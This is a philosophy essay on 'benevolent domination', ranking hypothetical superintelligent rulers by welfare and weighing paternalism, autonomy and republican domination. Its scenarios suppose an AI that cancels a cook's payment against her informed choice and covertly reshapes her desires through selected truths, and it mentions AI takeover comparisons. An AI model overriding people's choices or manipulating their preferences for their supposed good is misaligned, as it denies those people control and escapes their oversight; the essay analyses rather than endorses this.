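# Benevolent domination: ranking powerful agents that improve welfare while overriding autonomy

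## What benevolent domination is and how agents can be ranked by welfare

Benevolent domination is a relation in which a powerful agent aims at the welfare of the people in its power and achieves it, while they have no control over whether or how it interferes in their lives. Moral and political philosophers have mostly studied it through human examples, such as the kindly slaveholder, the well-meaning dictator, and the husband in a society that gives husbands the last word. Writers on artificial intelligence have since added a superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in almost every domain. A human ruler's competence or motives are always open to some doubt. A superintelligence could, at least in a thought experiment, know what would make people better off and aim at it, so an objection to its rule would have to rest on something other than its competence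 or motives.

Suppose a hospital cook decides to put her savings into opening a restaurant. A superintelligence that manages the country's payments shows her a forecast that the restaurant will close within two years and that she will spend the next ten paying off the debt. She believes the forecast but wants to try anyway, because she has wanted to for most of her life and would rather fail than never have done it. The system cancels the transfer. Its forecast is correct, and she is better off as a result. She keeps her job and her savings, her days are more pleasant than they would have been, and the disappointment fades. Many people will still feel that the system has done something objectionable. It is hard to say what that is, and how much it should count against the system if the alternative is one that would have let her go ahead and live worse.

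### The terms

Welfare is how well a person's life goes for that person. A promotion can raise someone's income but lower their welfare if the new job makes them miserable. Philosophers disagree about what welfare consists in, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the standard division into hedonist, desire and objective list theories. Whether the cook is better off depends partly on which theory we use. Hedonists think her welfare depends on how pleasant her life is. Desire theorists think it depends on whether she gets what she wants, so the loss of her restaurant has to be weighed against the savings. Objective list theorists think some things are good for her whether or not she wants or enjoys them, and these may include running her own affairs.

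Welfarism is the view that how good a state of affairs is depends only on the welfare of the individuals in it. If the residents of two towns fare equally well but one town has fairer elections, a welfarist ranks the towns equally, because the elections matter only for their effect on residents' lives. Bramble's *Welfarism* states the view in terms of possible worlds, meaning complete histories of the universe, and distinguishes a pure form from an impure one. Pure welfarists count only people's levels of welfare, while impure welfarists also count facts about that welfare, such as how evenly it is spread or whether people deserve it.

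Autonomy is governing one's own life by one's own judgement and choices. Someone who leaves law school to train as a carpenter against all advice exercises autonomy, even if the advice was good.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, an act is paternalistic if it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, happens without their consent, and is done only because the agent believes it will improve that person's welfare or otherwise promote their interests, values or good. A standard example is a law that makes motorcyclists wear helmets. The cancelled transfer also meets all three conditions. It would be a less clear case if the system had blocked the payment partly to protect the cook's future landlord. People can lack the chance to consent or refuse because they don't know what is being done to them, so a system that secretly discarded the cook's loan application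 for the cook's own good would be acting paternalistically too.

Overriding the cook's choice is hard paternalism because the choice was voluntary and, since she had read the forecast, informed. It is also what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls strong paternalism, which overrides a person's ends and not only their choice of means. The cook and the system agree about the forecast, but the system overrides her view of what is worth having. Soft paternalism is milder. In John Stuart Mill's example, a man is about to step onto a damaged bridge. A soft paternalist would hold him back only to find out whether he knows about the damage, and would then let him go on if he still wanted to. Much of what a superintelligence might do for people is probably of this mild kind, in which it tells them something they didn't know and they change their minds.

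Domination, in the republican political tradition, means being subject to a power to interfere that one does not control, whether or not the holder uses it. An employee whose boss can fire her at any time, for any reason, is dominated even if the boss likes her and has never fired anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) traces the word to the Latin *dominus*, a master, and reports that most theorists agree domination is unjust. The republicans who revived the idea in recent decades, above all Philip Pettit, mostly define domination by the structure of the power and argue separately about whether it is wrong. This leaves open, as it should, whether domination by a benevolent agent is acceptable. A definition that included injustice would settle that question in advance.

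To use a person merely as a means is to treat them as an instrument without respecting them as someone with ends of their own. People often use each other harmlessly, as when customers use waiters to get a meal and waiters use customers to get tips, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means*. But a surgeon who takes the vital organs of an unwilling person to save five patients uses that person merely as a means. Immanuel Kant's Formula of Humanity requires people to treat humanity "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means", and Kant allowed no exceptions.

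### Three things under one name

"Benevolent domination" can cover situations that have little in common beyond a powerful agent and a good result. The agent may override people for their own good, use some people for the good of others, or have the power to do either and never use it.

The system overrode the cook's choice for the cook's own good. Doing this doesn't require great or lasting power, since one friend can do it to another by hiding the car keys. It doesn't require domination either. If motorcyclists have an equal share in controlling the legislature that makes them wear helmets, the law overrides their choice without putting them at anyone's mercy.

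When an agent uses some people for others, the people harmed are not the people who benefit, so the surgeon looks benevolent only to someone who considers the donor and the five patients as a group. Two similar cases differ from the surgeon's. A ban on making cigarettes restricts manufacturers to protect smokers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes this as impure paternalism because the ban interferes with more people than it protects. But the manufacturers were supplying the harmful product, whereas the donor was harming no one. In the second case, a concert usher pushes a spectator aside to reach a child slipping through a balcony railing. On Samuel Kerstein's account, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia, the usher is not using the spectator, because the usher does not intend the spectator's presence to contribute to the rescue. The surgeon's plan differs because it needs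 the donor.

Republican theorists count power as domination even if its holder never uses it and so overrides and uses no one. Their example is a slaveholder who leaves the people he enslaves alone, since they can do as they like only while he allows it. Marilyn Friedman, whose objection the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, would confine domination to actual or attempted arbitrary interference. She points out that a devoted caregiver also has the capacity to harm the person in their care, and it seems odd to call that domination.

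### What a welfare criterion ranks

A welfare criterion is a rule that ranks powerful agents by the welfare other people would have if that agent held power. Social choice theorists, who study how to get from facts about individuals to a ranking for a whole society, can state such rules exactly. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, start from a set of alternatives. For each alternative *x* they write the welfare of persons 1 to *n* as a list:

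U(x) = (U₁(x), U₂(x), …, Uₙ(x))

Each alternative also comes with a description of everything else about it that might matter, such as people's rights. A welfarist rule ignores this description and ranks the alternatives by their lists. We can rank rulers this way by letting *x* be "this agent holds power" and *y* be "that agent holds power", then comparing the two lists.

Two agents with the same list therefore get the same rank, even if they treat people differently. *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off* makes this point about benefitism, the slightly broader assumption that the goodness of an alternative depends only on how it distributes benefits. Benefitism rules out respect for people's wills, including their consent, as a separate consideration.

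The word "other" makes the definition differ slightly from welfarism. Welfarists count everyone's welfare, including a superintelligence's if it had any. A welfare criterion for rulers excludes the ruler's own welfare, so an agent cannot rank higher by enjoying its position.

Ranking agents is different from judging a single act. Bramble notes that a theory of what makes worlds better also applies to actions, events and policies, so a welfarist can ask whether canceling this one transfer was for the best. The answer might be no even for an agent near the top of the ranking, because the ranking reflects how lives go under the agent's whole rule, and many good decisions can outweigh a few bad ones. Kantians ask instead whether the act wronged the cook, which they cannot learn from a list of welfare levels.

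The ranking also does not depend on who had a right to take power. An elected government and a usurper rank equally if people fare equally well under both. It is therefore consistent to believe that a certain system would be the best available ruler and that it would have no right to rule.

Some comparisons of powerful agents use a criterion other than welfare. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he presents as a rough research note, Davidson (2025) asks whether a human who used AI to seize the world would be worse than an AI that seized it. He tentatively concludes that this is plausible, partly because he expects future AI systems to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly selected human would. He compares the moral quality of the rulers, whereas a welfare ranking would compare how well people live under them. Neither comparison excuses a takeover,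 and Davidson calls AI takeover a serious risk.

### Four test agents

Four imaginary agents, each dealing with the same ten people, make the comparison definite.

| Agent | What the agent does | Welfare of the ten people |
|---|---|---|
| The Guardian | Overrides people's choices for their own good | 10 each |
| The Allocator | Uses one person, without consent, for the others | 12 for nine people, 0 for one |
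| The Restrained Ruler | Has the Guardian's power and never uses it against anyone's choice | 8 each |
| The Accountable Assistant | Serves people who can contest, correct and dismiss it | 8 each |

The Guardian cancels the cook's transfer. If the Allocator picks at random whose body or labour to use for the others' benefit, she has a nine in ten chance of a better life than the Guardian would give her and a one in ten chance of being the person used. The Restrained Ruler lets the transfer go through and the restaurant fail, although it could have stopped her. The Accountable Assistant does the same, but if it had tried to stop her, she and the others could have reversed the decision or got rid of the system.

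Some of these agents resemble scenarios in the literature on AI. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn 2017) summarises twelve futures from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. The Guardian is closest to his Benevolent Dictator, an AI that runs society by strict rules. Most people think this is a good thing, but those who disagree live under the same rules. His Protector God intervenes only in ways that preserve people's feeling of control, and hides so well that many doubt it exists. People might feel their lives were better under it than under the Benevolent Dictator, but they would have even less chance to object. The Zookeeper has no less power, but the humans it keeps feel like zoo animals and lament their fate, so a welfare criterion would rank it low. The Restrained Ruler has no exact counterpart. Tegmark's Gatekeeper interferes as little as it can, but it still interferes to prevent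 anyone from creating another superintelligence. His Enslaved God is under human control, like the Accountable Assistant, but its benefits depend on whichever humans are in charge, whereas all ten people can dismiss the Assistant.

The figures initially represent how good a person's life feels from the inside over their whole lifetime, which is roughly a hedonist's reading of welfare. Blackorby and colleagues would use a wider reading, since they list autonomy and liberty among the aspects of well-being, along with pleasure and good health. The narrow reading usefully keeps the benefit separate from the control, so that the control is not counted as a loss before the argument begins.

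On that reading, the numbers already include how people feel about their ruler. If the ten people resent the Guardian, the 10s account for that resentment, and the Restrained Ruler's 8s account for any unease about living under it. A critic who says people would be wretched under such a system may well be right about real systems, but that objection would require a table with different numbers. The Restrained Ruler and the Accountable Assistant are both deliberately given 8s, so any reason to prefer the Assistant has to come from something other than how people feel.

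The figures are only illustrative, as nobody has measured how people fare under a Guardian. We also assume that one scale fits all ten people. Without a common scale, it would make no sense to call the nine at 12 better off than the one at 0, or to weigh their gain against that person's loss. Blackorby and colleagues call this assumption cardinal full comparability, under which the scale's zero point and unit size can be changed only in the same way for everybody. Finally, we assume that the outcomes are certain. Someone choosing between real systems would have to assign probabilities to several possible lists for each agent, which is harder.

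The main positions disagree about different rows. Welfarists who take the figures as they stand prefer the Guardian to either agent with 8s, rank those two equally, and disagree with one another about the Allocator. People who think autonomy is itself part of welfare dispute the Guardian's 10s. Kantians object to how the Guardian and the Allocator get their results, whatever the results are. For them, the Allocator uses a person merely as a means, and the Guardian puts its own supposedly better judgement in place of the person's rational will, which Cholbi, in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, takes to be the wrong in paternalism. Republicans deny that the Restrained Ruler and the Accountable Assistant rank equally.

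## The welfarist case for ranking a benevolent dominator highly

Welfarists put the Guardian above the Accountable Assistant because all ten people fare better under it, and in their view nothing else about the two agents matters in its own right. The usual definition of welfarism comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who opposed it. In *Utilitarianism and Welfarism*, Sen (1979) separated utilitarianism into parts so that he could criticise it without criticising its consequentialism, the doctrine that only results make acts right or wrong. His lecture *Equality of What?* (1979) defines welfarism as judging a state of affairs entirely by its "utilities", his word for what the four agents' figures measure. Utilitarians add that the goodness of a set of utilities is their sum. Other welfarists don't use the sum and might, for instance, consider only how the worst-off person fares.

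Welfarists also differ over how much of morality the view covers. Ng (1990) applies it only to the assessment of consequences, which he thinks are ultimately good or bad only through their effects on individual utilities. A ranking of agents needs only this version of welfarism. Someone who accepts no more than this could agree that the Guardian's rule has the best results and still think that the Guardian wronged the cook by cancelling her transfer. *Welfarism in moral theory* (Moore and Crisp 1996) defends the stronger claim that the well-being of individuals is the only thing that fundamentally matters morally. On this view, a complaint on the cook's behalf would ultimately have to be about somebody's well-being. Moore and Crisp argue that criticisms of welfarism by Sen and three other philosophers fail.

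### A loss that nobody suffers

Welfarists ask anyone who thinks one world is worse than another to name a person for whom it is worse. Suppose the Restrained Ruler governs an island of ten people and the Accountable Assistant serves another island of ten. The people on the Assistant's island could dismiss it at any time but never want to, and the Ruler never stands in anyone's way. Each person on one island has a counterpart on the other who does the same things, enjoys them as much and dies as content. Someone who thinks the Assistant's island is better has to believe this even though nobody on it leads a better life. Welfarists find this incredible because they do not see how something can be a loss if it makes no difference to anyone's life.

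This argument conflates the claim that nothing can be bad unless it is bad for someone with the claim that nothing can be bad for a person who never feels its effects. The two aren't equally strong, since only hedonists need to accept the second. Suppose a man's friends despise him and hide it perfectly until he dies. Many people would say his life went worse than he thought, and a desire theorist can explain why, since he wanted real friends and didn't have them. Similarly, a woman on the Ruler's island who wants not to live at anyone's mercy fails to get something she wants, even if it never troubles her. This is a reason to assign her a lower welfare number, but it doesn't show that anything besides welfare matters.

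Welfarists can also explain why the Assistant's island looks better to so many people. Rulers with unchecked power have so often used it badly that people have good reason to fear it, and the fear persists even when a philosopher stipulates that this ruler is harmless. Welfarists also value free speech, fair trials and privacy, because these protections usually make lives go better. They only think the protections lose their value in a case where, by stipulation, they protect nobody from anything. It is hard to say whether this explanation discredits the intuition or merely describes where it came from, since evolution or upbringing could similarly explain the belief that welfare matters.

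### Ranking the four agents

Welfarism alone does not settle how to turn ten figures into a ranking. The simplest rule adds them up. Prioritarians, who give extra weight to benefits for the badly off, can instead add the square roots of the figures, so that each extra point counts for less the more someone already has. Another rule uses only the lowest figure. Pareto comparison ranks one agent above another if everyone is better off under it, and ranks two agents equally if everyone fares the same under both.

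| Rule | Guardian | Allocator | Restrained Ruler | Accountable Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 100 | 108 | 80 | 80 |
| Sum of square roots | 31.6 | 31.2 | 28.3 | 28.3 |
| Welfare of the worst off | 10 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Pareto comparison | Above both agents with 8s | Not ranked against any other | Below the Guardian, equal to the Assistant | Below the Guardian, equal to the Ruler |

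The Allocator has the highest total because each of its nine beneficiaries gets 2 points more than under the Guardian, a total gain of 18, while the person it uses loses 10. Sen objects that this way of counting lets even the smallest gain in the sum outweigh the most blatant inequality. He imagines dividing income between two people, one of whom has a disability and gets half as much utility from any given income as the other. Maximising the sum means giving the disabled person less income, so they are disadvantaged by both the disability and the division. A ruler who maximised total welfare would distribute a whole society's resources this way, giving them to whoever turns them into welfare most efficiently.

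On the prioritarian rule, going from 10 to 12 raises the square root of a person's welfare by about 0.30. Nine such gains add 2.72 to the total, and one person's fall from 10 to 0 subtracts 3.16, so the Guardian ranks narrowly ahead. If there were twelve people instead of ten, and the Allocator still used only one of them, it would overtake the Guardian by 38.1 to 37.9. The result also depends on where zero lies on the scale. With ten people, adding 10 to every welfare level leaves the gains and losses unchanged but puts the Allocator ahead by 45.4 to 44.7. Cardinal full comparability, which lets us shift the zero point for everyone together, is therefore too weak an assumption for this rule. A prioritarian needs a meaningful zero, such as a life with nothing good or bad in it.

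Under the worst-off rule, the Allocator comes last however many people it benefits. People often attribute this rule to John Rawls, but Sen notes that Rawls applied it to social primary goods, such as income and liberties, not to utility. Sen also describes a refinement called leximin, which breaks a tie between the worst-off people in two states by comparing the second worst-off, then the third, and so on. Leximin ranks the Restrained Ruler and the Assistant equally because their welfare levels match at every rank.

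The Allocator thus comes first, second, last or is unranked, depending on the rule. The four rules agree on everything else. They all rank the Guardian above the Assistant, as would any rule that ranks one agent above another whenever everyone is better off under it. Some economists have based an argument against all values besides welfare on this point. Giving more weight to equality or to the worst off cannot reverse the order, because both agents treat all ten people alike and the Guardian gives each of them more. The Ruler and the Assistant tie under all four rules because they have the same list.

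### Mill's reasons against interference

Mill was a utilitarian, yet he is the best-known opponent of paternalism. In *On Liberty* (1859), he held that society may coerce a competent adult only to prevent harm to others, and that the person's own good "is not a sufficient warrant".

Mill's reason was that each person cares more about their own well-being than anyone else does, except for a few people close to them, and that even the most ordinary man or woman knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than an outsider can. People often summarise this as the claim that each of us is the best judge of our own interests, but Mill never quite claimed that, as the philosopher Gerald Dworkin points out in a review of *Against Autonomy*, Sarah Conly's recent defence of paternalism. Dworkin thinks Mill may also have assumed that people are best at choosing the means to their own ends.

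Outsiders have to rely on general presumptions, which may be false and, even when true, are easy to misapply to a particular person. When the public interferes in purely personal conduct, Mill thinks, the odds are that it does so "wrongly, and in the wrong place". A majority can usually tell how behaviour would affect its own interests, but when it judges what is good for other people it is often only expressing distaste, as the Puritans did when they suppressed music, dancing and the theatre. Coercion can also backfire, because people of independent character rebel and make a point of doing the opposite, which is how Mill explains the coarse manners of Charles II's time. If we leave people to ruin themselves, the rest of us at least learn from the result. Mill concludes that a person's errors do far less harm than letting others constrain him to "what they deem his good".

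By stipulation, the Guardian is right about what is good for each person, so Mill's points about concern and knowledge no longer apply. His point about general presumptions doesn't apply either. A legislature has to write one rule for everybody, but the Guardian knows the cook's temperament, her finances and the local competition, and can decide her case individually. It also wouldn't be imposing a majority's distastes on her.

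Mill's points about rebellion and example hold however accurate the controller is, because they concern how people respond to control. The cook may become defiant or sullen, and her neighbours lose the chance to learn from her failed restaurant. But an agent that made no mistakes would allow for these effects before acting, and the Guardian's 10s already include them. If the effects are large, the Guardian will rarely override anyone. It might spend most of its time showing people forecasts and arguing with them, and cancel one transfer in ten years. That would make it a more tolerable ruler without lowering its rank. Mill also argued that people develop their faculties by choosing for themselves, which led him to reject even a good despot. That argument is a reason to question the 10s themselves.

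### Conly and Arneson

Some recent philosophers think Mill's reasons often fail to rule out paternalism even by human governments. In *Against Autonomy* (2013), Conly wants the state to ban cigarettes and trans fats, shrink restaurant portions, raise required savings and limit personal debt. She argues that people object to such laws because they think of us as rational agents well suited to running our own lives, when psychologists have shown that in many situations we are not. She describes a man about to drink antifreeze that he takes for a sports drink. Anyone would stop him, by grabbing his arm if he refused to listen. Conly thinks many ordinary choices are like this, except that giving people the facts doesn't always help. Smokers have heard the warnings, and motorcyclists without helmets "sort of know" the risk but don't imagine the injury vividly enough to act on it. She considers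 several ways to limit paternalism, such as allowing it only for involuntary acts, and finds that none works. She is left with a cost-benefit test that counts the psychological and social burdens of interference among the costs.

Conly's view supports less of what the Guardian does than the title *Against Autonomy* suggests. A 2014 review describes the book's position as means-only paternalism, in which the government helps people achieve their own goals and doesn't choose goals for them. The cook has made no mistake about means, so Conly would have to let the transfer go through, unless she could show that the cook doesn't really grasp what ten years of repayments are like. Conly also opposes autocracy, arguing that because everyone reasons badly, nothing justifies giving one group power over the rest, and that paternalistic laws should come from an elected government. This is a good reason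 not to hand power to other humans, but a superintelligence would not share our weaknesses, so Conly would need a different objection to its rule.

Dworkin objects to punishing people for imprudence. Unlike a reckless driver, a motorcyclist without a helmet endangers only himself, and Dworkin doesn't think he deserves the state's condemnation. This is a serious problem for criminal bans but hardly applies to the Guardian, which doesn't need to punish anyone. Cancelling a transfer is more like using a car that won't start until the driver buckles up, a measure Dworkin says his objection doesn't rule out.

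He also objects that Conly treats liberty only as something to promote, so that we may curtail it in one case to get more of it overall. We can instead honour a value by refusing to violate it, even when violating it would produce more of it. His example is the right of competent patients to refuse treatment, such as Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse transfusions and cancer patients who refuse chemotherapy in order to stay fertile. We uphold this right knowing that interference would sometimes protect the patient's own autonomy, and he doubts that consequentialists can justify upholding it. A welfarist can answer that the right protects patients from fallible doctors. This is plausible for actual hospitals, but it implies that the right would serve no purpose if the doctor were infallible, and many people will not accept that.

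Richard Arneson changed his mind about paternalism. In *Mill versus Paternalism* (1980) he defended something close to a complete ban on it, "not very consistently or successfully", as he later put it. By the time of *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* (2005), he thought there was no successful case against hard paternalism. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg held that the harm people do to themselves by sufficiently voluntary choices is never a good reason for a criminal prohibition. Arneson replies that a right can protect an important interest and still, in a particular case, protect very little of it. Your right to your property covers even a spare shirt button, for example. A seat-belt law and a theocracy that dictates nearly every important choice both infringe a right against paternalism, but the seat-belt law hardly reduces anyone's control over their life and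 may well save it. He thinks it is fanatical to insist on the right in such a case, however much doing so harms the person it protects. Arneson also counts autonomy as a key part of a good life, and thinks a life of being ordered about is a bad one. His argument therefore gives much stronger support to a Guardian that occasionally blocks a disastrous choice than to one that manages people's days.

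Arneson also asks who loses from a ban on paternalism. People differ in how well they choose, largely because of genes and upbringing. Good choosers avoid bad options anyway, so they gain little when the state removes those options. Bad choosers gain more, and they tend to be worse off already. Antipaternalism, he concludes, looks like "an ideology of the good choosers". The figures for the four agents don't reflect this difference, because everyone under the Assistant has 8. Suppose instead that five good choosers have 11 and five bad choosers have 5. The total is still 80, but the sum of square roots falls from 28.3 to 27.8 and the worst off have only 5, so someone who gives priority to the badly off has even more reason to prefer the Guardian. However, each good chooser would now lose a point by moving to the Guardian's 10, so Pareto comparison no longer ranks the Guardian higher. Arneson's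 argument strengthens the fairness case for paternalism, but defenders who rely on it can no longer claim that everyone benefits.

Voigt, in *Paternalism and equality*, thinks the argument adds something the debate had neglected, but she raises several difficulties. The argument works only if the inequalities would have been unfair, and many egalitarians consider inequalities fair when they result from voluntary choices. Arneson answers that luck largely determines how well people choose. It is also hard to find options that are bad for everyone. Some women, for example, knowingly continue high-risk pregnancies because having a biological child matters so much to them. An agent that decides case by case could handle this, but it would have more trouble with Voigt's worry that sorting people into good and bad choosers treats some of them as less than equals. Compared with a superintelligence,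 all ten people are bad choosers, so they would be equal to one another but not to their ruler.

Edmundson (2005) replies on Feinberg's behalf in *Comments on Richard Arneson's "Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism"*. Arneson thinks people have a duty not to waste their lives, and that coercion may be justified when someone fails badly enough in that duty. Edmundson objects that this requires an "ideal-regarding" concept of interests, which measures a person's interests against an ideal of how to live and not simply by what that person wants. He allows that this may be a concession worth making, though he thinks Feinberg saw its size as a powerful case against paternalism. Defenders of the Guardian face the same objection, because when they call the cook better off without her restaurant, they judge her life by a standard she has considered and rejected.

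### Judging the rule instead of the act

Some utilitarians oppose paternalism without thinking it always does harm. They judge rules by their results, and acts by whether the best rules allow them. Arneson's entry on paternalism in the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy* (1998) reports one such argument, that permitting paternalism does less good in the long run than strictly banning it. Officials who are allowed to interfere when it helps will also interfere when they wrongly believe it helps. Feinberg and Arneson both read Mill's ban on paternalism as a strategy for maximising utility. Dworkin, in his essay *Paternalism*, doubts that utilitarian reasons can support a ban as nearly absolute as Mill's, because interference will clearly do more good in some cases.

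Such a utilitarian's view of the Guardian depends on who has to follow the rule. A rule for the Guardian alone needs no safeguard against error, so it should let the Guardian override people exactly when that makes their lives go better. A strict ban would turn the Guardian into the Restrained Ruler and leave each person 2 points worse off. A rule for all powerful agents also has to cover those that wrongly believe they are Guardians. Suppose these agents interfere so badly that the people under them end up with 4 points each. If more than a third of powerful agents are like this, people do better on average under a ban, which leaves everyone with 8. An indirect utilitarian can therefore rank the Guardian above the Assistant and still support a rule that forbids any agent to act as the Guardian does.

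## The view that autonomy is itself part of welfare

The figures that put the Guardian above the Accountable Assistant measure only how a life feels to the person living it. Someone who thinks welfare includes more can also rank agents by welfare, as the welfarists do, and still reject their ranking. They might think, for example, that the cook is worse off because giving up her restaurant was not her own decision.

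### What the theories of welfare imply about the Guardian

Hedonists leave the 10s unchanged. Jeremy Bentham measured a pleasure by its duration and intensity, so a pleasant evening counts the same whether the cook chose it or the Guardian arranged it. Mill thought some pleasures were also higher in quality than others. A hedonist who agreed could mark the Guardian down if its people missed the pleasure of working something out for themselves, but would give full marks to a Guardian that supplied this pleasure too. Sumner (1992), in *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure*, objects that classical hedonism overrides people's authority to decide which goods to pursue in their own lives. One version requires them always to prefer the more pleasant feeling, and another requires them to be indifferent between a real experience and an equally enjoyable illusion. A hedonist who scores the cook's life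 ignores her preference for trying and failing, much as the Guardian did.

Desire theorists take her preference seriously but disagree about which desires count. If only present desires count, cancelling the transfer makes her worse off at that moment. The same theory goes wrong in a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A boy whose mother won't let him go to a nightclub holds a gun to his head and wants to pull the trigger to spite her. A Guardian that took the gun away would frustrate his strongest present desire, but it is hard to believe that this would be bad for him.

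Most desire theorists therefore consider a whole life, but they can't just count the satisfied desires in it. Derek Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong craving for it every morning, which the addict can always satisfy for free. The addict's life contains thousands of extra satisfied desires and seems no better for them. One solution is to give priority to desires about one's life as a whole, such as the desire not to be an addict. This priority counts heavily against the Guardian in the cook's case, since she has wanted a restaurant for most of her life.

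Another solution is to count only the desires a person would have if she knew all the relevant facts. Consider an orphan who grows up in a monastery and turns down work outside it because he has no idea what that life would be like. A Guardian might rightly judge that he would be happier outside. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the theory, giving him something he would want if he knew more doesn't benefit him unless he actually comes to want it. The Guardian would first have to show him what life outside is like, and the Assistant could do that just as well. On this theory, overriding people helps mainly when they act against what they knowingly want more, as when a smoker trying to quit reaches for a cigarette. If the cook would still want the restaurant after fully understanding what ten years of repayments involve, cancelling the transfer takes away something that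 matters to her welfare.

But informed desires can be strange. John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some people who would let the cook have her restaurant hesitate to say counting grass is the best life for the mathematician. They may be assuming that running a restaurant is worth wanting and counting grass isn't, which is closer to an objective list theory.

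An objective list need not include autonomy. A Guardian whose list is health, knowledge and friendship could try to force all three on people. But philosophers such as James Griffin and Connie Rosati have argued for including autonomy. If they are right, the cancelled transfer deprives the cook of something good for her, even if she soon stops minding. Other theorists hold that the items on the list benefit a person only if she enjoys or wants them. On that view, a man who is glad to leave his decisions to someone else may lose nothing under the Guardian, while the cook loses a good deal, so it would be a mistake to give all ten people the same figure.

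Sen's capability approach assesses people's lives by what they are able to do and be. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, formalise it in order to define when an AI system really assists someone. A person *i* chooses resources *x*ᵢ from the set *X*ᵢ within her reach. What she can do with them depends on her own characteristics *c*ᵢ and on the society she lives in, *s*ᵢ. Someone with strong legs can live safely in a two-storey house, for example, but may no longer be able to when she is old. A pattern of use *f* turns her resources into functionings, the things she actually does and is:

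*b*ᵢ = *f*(*x*ᵢ; *s*ᵢ, *c*ᵢ)

Her freedom, *Q*ᵢ, is the set of combinations of functionings she could reach by choosing other resources or using them differently. Sen's standard illustration compares a person who is fasting with one who is starving. They may be equally hungry, but only the person who is fasting could eat.

The Guardian improves the cook's actual life, at least in comfort, but removes from *Q*ᵢ every life in which she runs a restaurant. The Assistant leaves those lives open. People don't necessarily have more capability overall under the Assistant, because a Guardian that cured their illnesses might open more lives than it closed. Sen rejects welfarism, so anyone who uses his approach within a welfare criterion has to add the claim that a person's real opportunities are part of how well her life goes.

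### Desires that the ruler has shaped

If welfare consists in getting what one wants, a powerful agent can raise it by changing the world to fit people's desires or by changing their desires to fit the world. Suppose that instead of cancelling the transfer, the Guardian spends the previous year showing the cook more stories about failed restaurants, introducing her to people who are happy in their jobs, and slowing her suppliers' replies, until her enthusiasm fades. She drops the plan and is glad she did. The Guardian has bypassed her judgement, but a desire theorist who looks only at the result will find no unmet desire. A ruler that could produce any desire could do even better by making people want whatever is easiest to supply, as Parfit's drug does.

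Engineers who try to make AI systems act on people's preferences face a version of this problem. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that the usual methods treat preferences as fixed, whereas people construct them from reasons and values and may later change them. When preferences change, it is unclear what aligning a system with them would mean. The paper proposes holding a general-purpose assistant to a standard of what a good assistant does. That standard could forbid steering people towards easily satisfied desires, which preference matching alone does not forbid.

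We could judge the cook's life by the desires she had before the Guardian changed them. That would protect her, but it would also count against any teacher who gave a pupil new ambitions. If we judge by her later desires, the Guardian shapes the standard we use to judge it. How she came to have a desire seems to matter, and philosophers have faced this question over adaptive preferences, the desires of people who have scaled down their hopes to fit what they can get. Sen and Sumner both doubt that such people's satisfaction shows that their lives are going well. Sumner's examples include a beggar without hope and a dominated housewife.

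This kind of adaptation can happen without anyone planning it. After twenty years of cancelled transfers, the people under the Guardian may stop thinking about restaurants, and the Guardian will then rarely override anyone. A low rate of interference can therefore result either from a ruler's restraint or from its people having given up.

Sumner's solution, in *Welfare, Happiness and Ethics* (1996), is that welfare consists in authentic happiness, which means that a person's satisfaction with her life counts only if it is informed and autonomous. Petersen (2008), in *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?*, spells out the two requirements. In the parts of her life that matter to her, her satisfaction must not rest on false beliefs, and it must not result from things like coercion, indoctrination or exploitation. The housewife may know everything about her marriage and still fail the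 autonomy requirement, because she never had the chance to form her own values.

Happiness here must be autonomous to count as welfare, but autonomy adds no welfare of its own, so a free but miserable person gains nothing from it. In his 1992 article, Sumner says that we value autonomy for the good it does in people's lives, and that nothing can make a life better or worse unless it affects the person's experience. If the Guardian conditioned people into contentment, their 10s would not count as welfare. If it only cancelled the transfer and left the cook's mind alone, she might keep most of her 10, provided she came to be satisfied by her own standards.

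Petersen doubts Sumner's information requirement. In his example, a stranger points a gun at your head, says he will kill you when he has counted to ten, reaches ten and walks away. The gun was a toy, so your terror rested on a false belief. Petersen argues that Sumner would have to deny that your welfare was negative while you stood there, which is hard to accept. The requirement would also imply that a ruler could control people with invented dangers without making their lives go badly. A more limited requirement, which discounted deluded happiness but still counted deluded misery, would avoid this result, but Sumner would need to explain why the two should be treated differently.

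Sumner also lets people who discover a deception decide how well their lives were going while it lasted. Petersen replies that this leaves it unclear which later judgement has authority. A Guardian could confess to having steered people for decades and find that they didn't mind, perhaps because it had taught them not to. Bognar (2010), in *Authentic Happiness*, argues that Sumner's conditions lead him to an extreme form of subjectivism, which would seem to leave few grounds for questioning people's approval once they had given it.

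A superintelligence raises a further difficulty, because Sumner doesn't say exactly what autonomy is. Crude indoctrination is easy to recognise, but a superintelligence could get the cook to give up the restaurant without lying to her or threatening her, just by choosing which truths to mention and in what order. If it could as easily have led her to the opposite decision, it is hard to call the decision hers, even though she was well informed and nobody coerced her. People often influence one another with selected truths too, but the superintelligence's influence seems worse because it controls the outcome so completely. Neither requirement, as Petersen states them, directly measures that degree of control.

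*Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* places authentic happiness among theories on which well-being is a relation a person has to her own life, such as satisfaction or endorsement. In *Sovereign Virtue* (2000), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not Gerald Dworkin, who reviewed Conly) holds that nothing makes a person's life better unless she endorses it. He allows that paternalism can help people get what they already want, as seat-belt laws do for those who want to survive a crash. But he objects to what he calls critical paternalism, which tries to give people a better life than the one they think good. He thinks it defeats itself, because if the cook never comes to think her life is better without the restaurant, then it isn't better, and the Guardian has failed to improve it.

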